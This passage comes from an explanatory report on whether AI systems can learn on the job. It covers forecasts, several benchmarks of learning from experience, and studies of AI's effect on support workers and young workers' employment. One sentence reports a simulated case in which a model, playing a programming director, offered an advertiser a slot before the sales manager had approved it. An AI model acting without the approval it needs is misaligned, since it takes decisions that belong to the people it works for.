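Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December 2026, no publicly available system had solved it. In September O'Neill was still describing the problem of forgetting, and in late November Patel still could not use a model as his editor.

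In an interview recorded in August 2026 and translated in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), Douglas said that eighteen months earlier he had written nearly all his code line by line. He could now give a model one or two days' work, as he might a junior colleague. This is an improvement in how long a model can work alone, and it could happen without the model learning anything from one assignment to the next.

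Some systems do part of what Douglas predicted. O'Neill described how Cursor, which makes programming tools, tests an updated version of its Composer model every five hours and releases the update if it scores better. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen model, and the module updates its own weights when something unexpected happens. Google's later Nested Learning design combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

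In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a 27-billion-parameter model that can adjust its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) thinks people may come to see Fan's paper as a turning point. The researchers tested the method by giving the model a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models did better. Although repairing a fault is some way from learning what a new employer wants, the test shows a model making useful changes to its own weights.

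Forecasts for the next few years still differ widely. Sequoia Capital quotes Sutton as saying that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", and he has founded a laboratory to build systems that learn continuously. Amodei said in February that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. His hunch was that an AI had a roughly even chance of matching Patel's experienced editor within one to three years.

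A laboratory that found a working method for continual learning might not release it immediately. Amodei has said that withholding continual learning might be a safety measure. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps changing after them. Patel nevertheless expects competition to push laboratories towards earlier release. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it in June 2026. If a model learned from its users, a company that waited that long to release it would lose four months of their experience.

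## Tests of whether AI systems improve with experience

Patel judged AI by his own podcast work, and Amodei's best example was programming. In 2026 researchers began to measure more directly the disputed ability of AI systems to learn from experience. They gave the systems a series of related tasks and checked whether doing the earlier ones improved results on the later ones. Economists have also studied whether a firm can do without such learning if it builds an AI from what its experienced workers already know.

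### Measuring the gain from experience

A system's scores may rise over a series of tasks only because the later tasks are easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) controls for this by running each system on the same tasks with and without its history of earlier tasks and results. Any consistent difference in scores between the two must come from experience.

The tasks cover six domains: software engineering, radio-spectrum monitoring, medical cohort studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. In the database domain, a system answers 40 questions about product reviews stored in tables with cryptic names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more if it uses fewer, so remembering how the tables work helps. Halfway through, the researchers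 rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of what the system has learned wrong.

The researchers measured learning as

normalised gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If the maximum score is 1 and a system averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A stronger system that goes from 0.90 to 0.925 also gains 25%, because it too closes a quarter of the distance to the maximum.

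The largest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, at a cost of about $18 per run, and 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, at about $63. It gained slightly more, 20.2%, with Mem0, which stores memories and retrieves the relevant ones, but it reached higher scores with full history.

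Results also varied widely between domains around the average of 25.4%. Sonnet 4.6 clearly learned in sales forecasting and spectrum monitoring, but hardly at all in poker, the medical studies or software engineering. The software result doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about programming. The system fixed 19 issues in one codebase and scored more for using fewer steps, but remembering its earlier fixes hardly helped. Perhaps it could find what it needed by reading the code each time, as Amodei would expect, or perhaps it failed to use what it had seen.

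Some systems lost what they had learned. GPT-5.4, when given its full history, improved while conditions stayed the same but carried almost nothing over when they changed. Asawa and colleagues also often saw systems stick to an early belief after feedback had shown it to be wrong.

These results come from series of only 12 to 120 tasks, which is short compared with Patel's six months with an editor. The researchers did not test any system that updates its weights, and developers have since replaced the models they did test. There is also no human score to compare with 25.4%, although the researchers are preparing one for some of the tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard page.

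### How people compare

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested people and newer models on the same 20 text games. The researchers wrote the games with hidden rules that a model could not know from training. In one game, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. Each player gets five attempts at a game, or ten at each of the five hardest. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code.

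The researchers scaled scores so that 100 is the best known or estimated result for the game. The peak is a player's best score, the average covers all attempts, and the learning slope is the points gained per attempt, measured by fitting a straight line to the scores.

| Player | Peak | Average | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
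| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Top three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |

The best students reached a higher peak than either model and improved faster, though both models had higher averages. The researchers chose the top students in each game by their peak scores, so the "best student" is a composite of whoever did best in each of the 20 games. This favours people who had one lucky attempt. It probably also raises their measured rate of improvement, since a player who starts badly and ends with a very high score is likely to be chosen. The models' figures average three separate trials per game, with no such selection.

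Both models do much better than the full group of students on every measure, and their learning slopes are about twice as high. An employer choosing between an AI and a typical applicant would care more about this comparison than about the one with the best of 30. But it provides little evidence about an employee who has months to learn and a career at stake. Some students may have lost interest. In a game about predicting a machine's behaviour, one of the two top scorers ran 40 tests in the first attempt and none in the last.

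The result also depends on the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and keep files. All the models in the table used a harness called OpenCode. The older Claude Opus 5 had a learning slope of 5.13 in OpenCode but 6.59 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Its peak in Claude Code, 81.8, was also higher than Opus 5.5's peak in the table. The table may therefore understate what the newer models can learn.

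Li and colleagues also compared ways of remembering earlier attempts. Across three models, supplying the raw record of every attempt gave the highest average score and learning slope, but not the highest peak. With Kimi K3, the raw record gave a slope of 4.69, compared with 3.35 for the best method that summarised the record. With Opus 5, one summarising method had a slightly higher slope than the raw record, and another reached a peak of 66.1, compared with 60.9 for the raw record.

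A summary can hurt an agent's performance. In one run of a game about combining gems, the agent tried to fuse jade with opal and got slag. A later version of its instructions prohibited any fusion at that level or the next, including untried combinations, and its score stuck at 83 out of a possible 791. With the raw record, the agent could have seen that it had tried only one pair.

Patel would want to know whether a model can apply a lesson when the details change, as they do from one podcast episode to the next. In half of the games, the characters or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions where nothing changed. Opus 5 kept about 86% of its learning slope when the details changed, but the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 kept only 46%. Sonnet 5 learned faster than Opus 5 when the same game repeated exactly, so a test without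 changes would have reversed their ranking.

### Carrying lessons from one task to the next

Workers also need to apply lessons from one project to another. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with an AI intern in a test called Trainee-Bench. The agent worked through a day of office tasks, received feedback on what it had missed, and wrote down lessons. On the second day it did the same kinds of task with different details. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33, although both improved slightly on the hard tasks. Their lessons covered the steps they had missed on the first day, but they often failed at different steps on the second.

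Hints from a person helped far more, raising GPT-4o's score on a set of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. The model could therefore use good advice but could not produce it from its own mistakes. Both models are now old, and two days is a short time to learn a job.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues tested newer models on series of three to five machine-learning tasks, each with a 30-minute limit. All five agents worked faster when they kept their files and history from earlier tasks. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they scored an average of 24 points higher, out of 100, than agents that started afresh, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly higher final score with its history, by 7.6 points, while the stronger Opus 5 scored slightly lower.

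The time saved could be useful to an employer, but most of it came from reaching a first working solution sooner. After the researchers adjusted for the timing and quality of that first solution, no agent improved faster with its history than without it. In one group of forecasting tasks, they also gave agents notes from either the same series or an unrelated one. Notes from the same series changed how the agents started but did not reliably improve their final results.

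Experience from other tasks can also mislead a model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found that such experience raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *AGENTCL*, designed some series of tasks so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later, and compared them with ordinary series that weren't designed this way. In the ordinary series, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. Typical office work probably falls between the two, since only some tasks depend on earlier ones.

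The benchmarks described so far mostly test what a model can do with text and files, and do not test the weight changes that many researchers expect continual learning to require. Researchers have separately trained agents to operate software through its screens, updating the agents' weights as new tasks arrive. According to *CGL*, earlier methods for this adapted slowly and made agents forget old tasks. *Agent-Dice* (2026) presents a method for merging successive updates that performs well while changing few of the weights. The methods in both papers are closer to Cursor's frequent model updates than to how an employee learns.

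### Capturing what workers already know

A firm may not need an AI that learns on the job if it can train one on the work of people who did. The best evidence for this comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. It introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

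The assistant raised the number of problems each person solved per hour by 15% on average. For less experienced and less skilled workers, the gain was about 30%. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months in the job who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months who did not.

The assistant's developer had trained it on records of past chats, including how each chat turned out and whether the worker was a top performer. The best workers did not have to explain what they did well, because the model could find the patterns in their replies and pass them on to newcomers, much as the second crew at the car plant inherited the first crew's improvements. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, people who had used it kept some of their gains, which suggests that they had learned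 from it.

This is strong evidence that an AI can capture some tacit knowledge without learning on the job itself. But support chats suit this method unusually well, because each one leaves a complete written record and the company soon knows whether the customer's problem is solved. The people using the assistant could also reject its bad suggestions. It is less clear how a firm would capture an editor's taste in clips, because a record of the finished edits leaves out most of what the editor considered and rejected. When a new fault appears in the product, somebody has to work out the answer before a model can learn it from the records.

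A firm can also give an AI its handbook and files, as it would a new employee. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single simulated workdays in 60 occupations, with other models playing their coworkers. The models passed 92.8% of the technical checks, but 69.7% of those that depended on relations with other people, such as whose approval they needed. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra, playing a television programming director, offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to it.

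Such mistakes do not necessarily come from a lack of experience in the organisation. Fifty-four professionals did the same workdays, also as newcomers, and the average model did better than they did on everything except discretion, where it did no better. The researchers made sure that the model could find out what each check required from material available during the day. The test therefore leaves out knowledge that a firm never writes down, and it does not measure how much better than the model a professional would be after six months.

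### Whose jobs have changed

If AI can replace what people learn from books more easily than what they learn at work, it should affect beginners first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025 and updated a year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) look for this pattern in US records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

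They find no sign of widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

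The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more to support their own work.

The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, more readily than tacit knowledge. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the update, reports that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

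The hiring example from Becker's model shows how this could happen even if trained people remain valuable. The new hire earns 50 per period and produces 30 at first and 80 later. If an AI can supply the first 30 for 10, the beginner's early output is worth only 10 to the employer, and the loss in the first period rises from 20 to 40. This exceeds the later gain of 30, so the employer stops hiring beginners but keeps the people it has already trained. Beginners could become worth hiring again by accepting lower pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has adjusted and base pay has not.

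This explanation fits the payroll figures, but other causes may account for much of the gap. The most serious objection is that graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. Among firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to about 9 points, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. But education is largely a way of acquiring codified knowledge, so controlling for it may remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

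The timing is also uncertain, because more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT appeared, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap has since grown well beyond that level. Some critics blame higher interest rates, but the gap barely changes when the researchers allow for them, and it kept widening long after rates peaked.

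The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on how the researchers set them up. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline. The evidence on tacit knowledge is weaker still because it is based on classifications of whole occupations, so it cannot show what an individual 24-year-old had yet to learn or whether an AI could have learned it.
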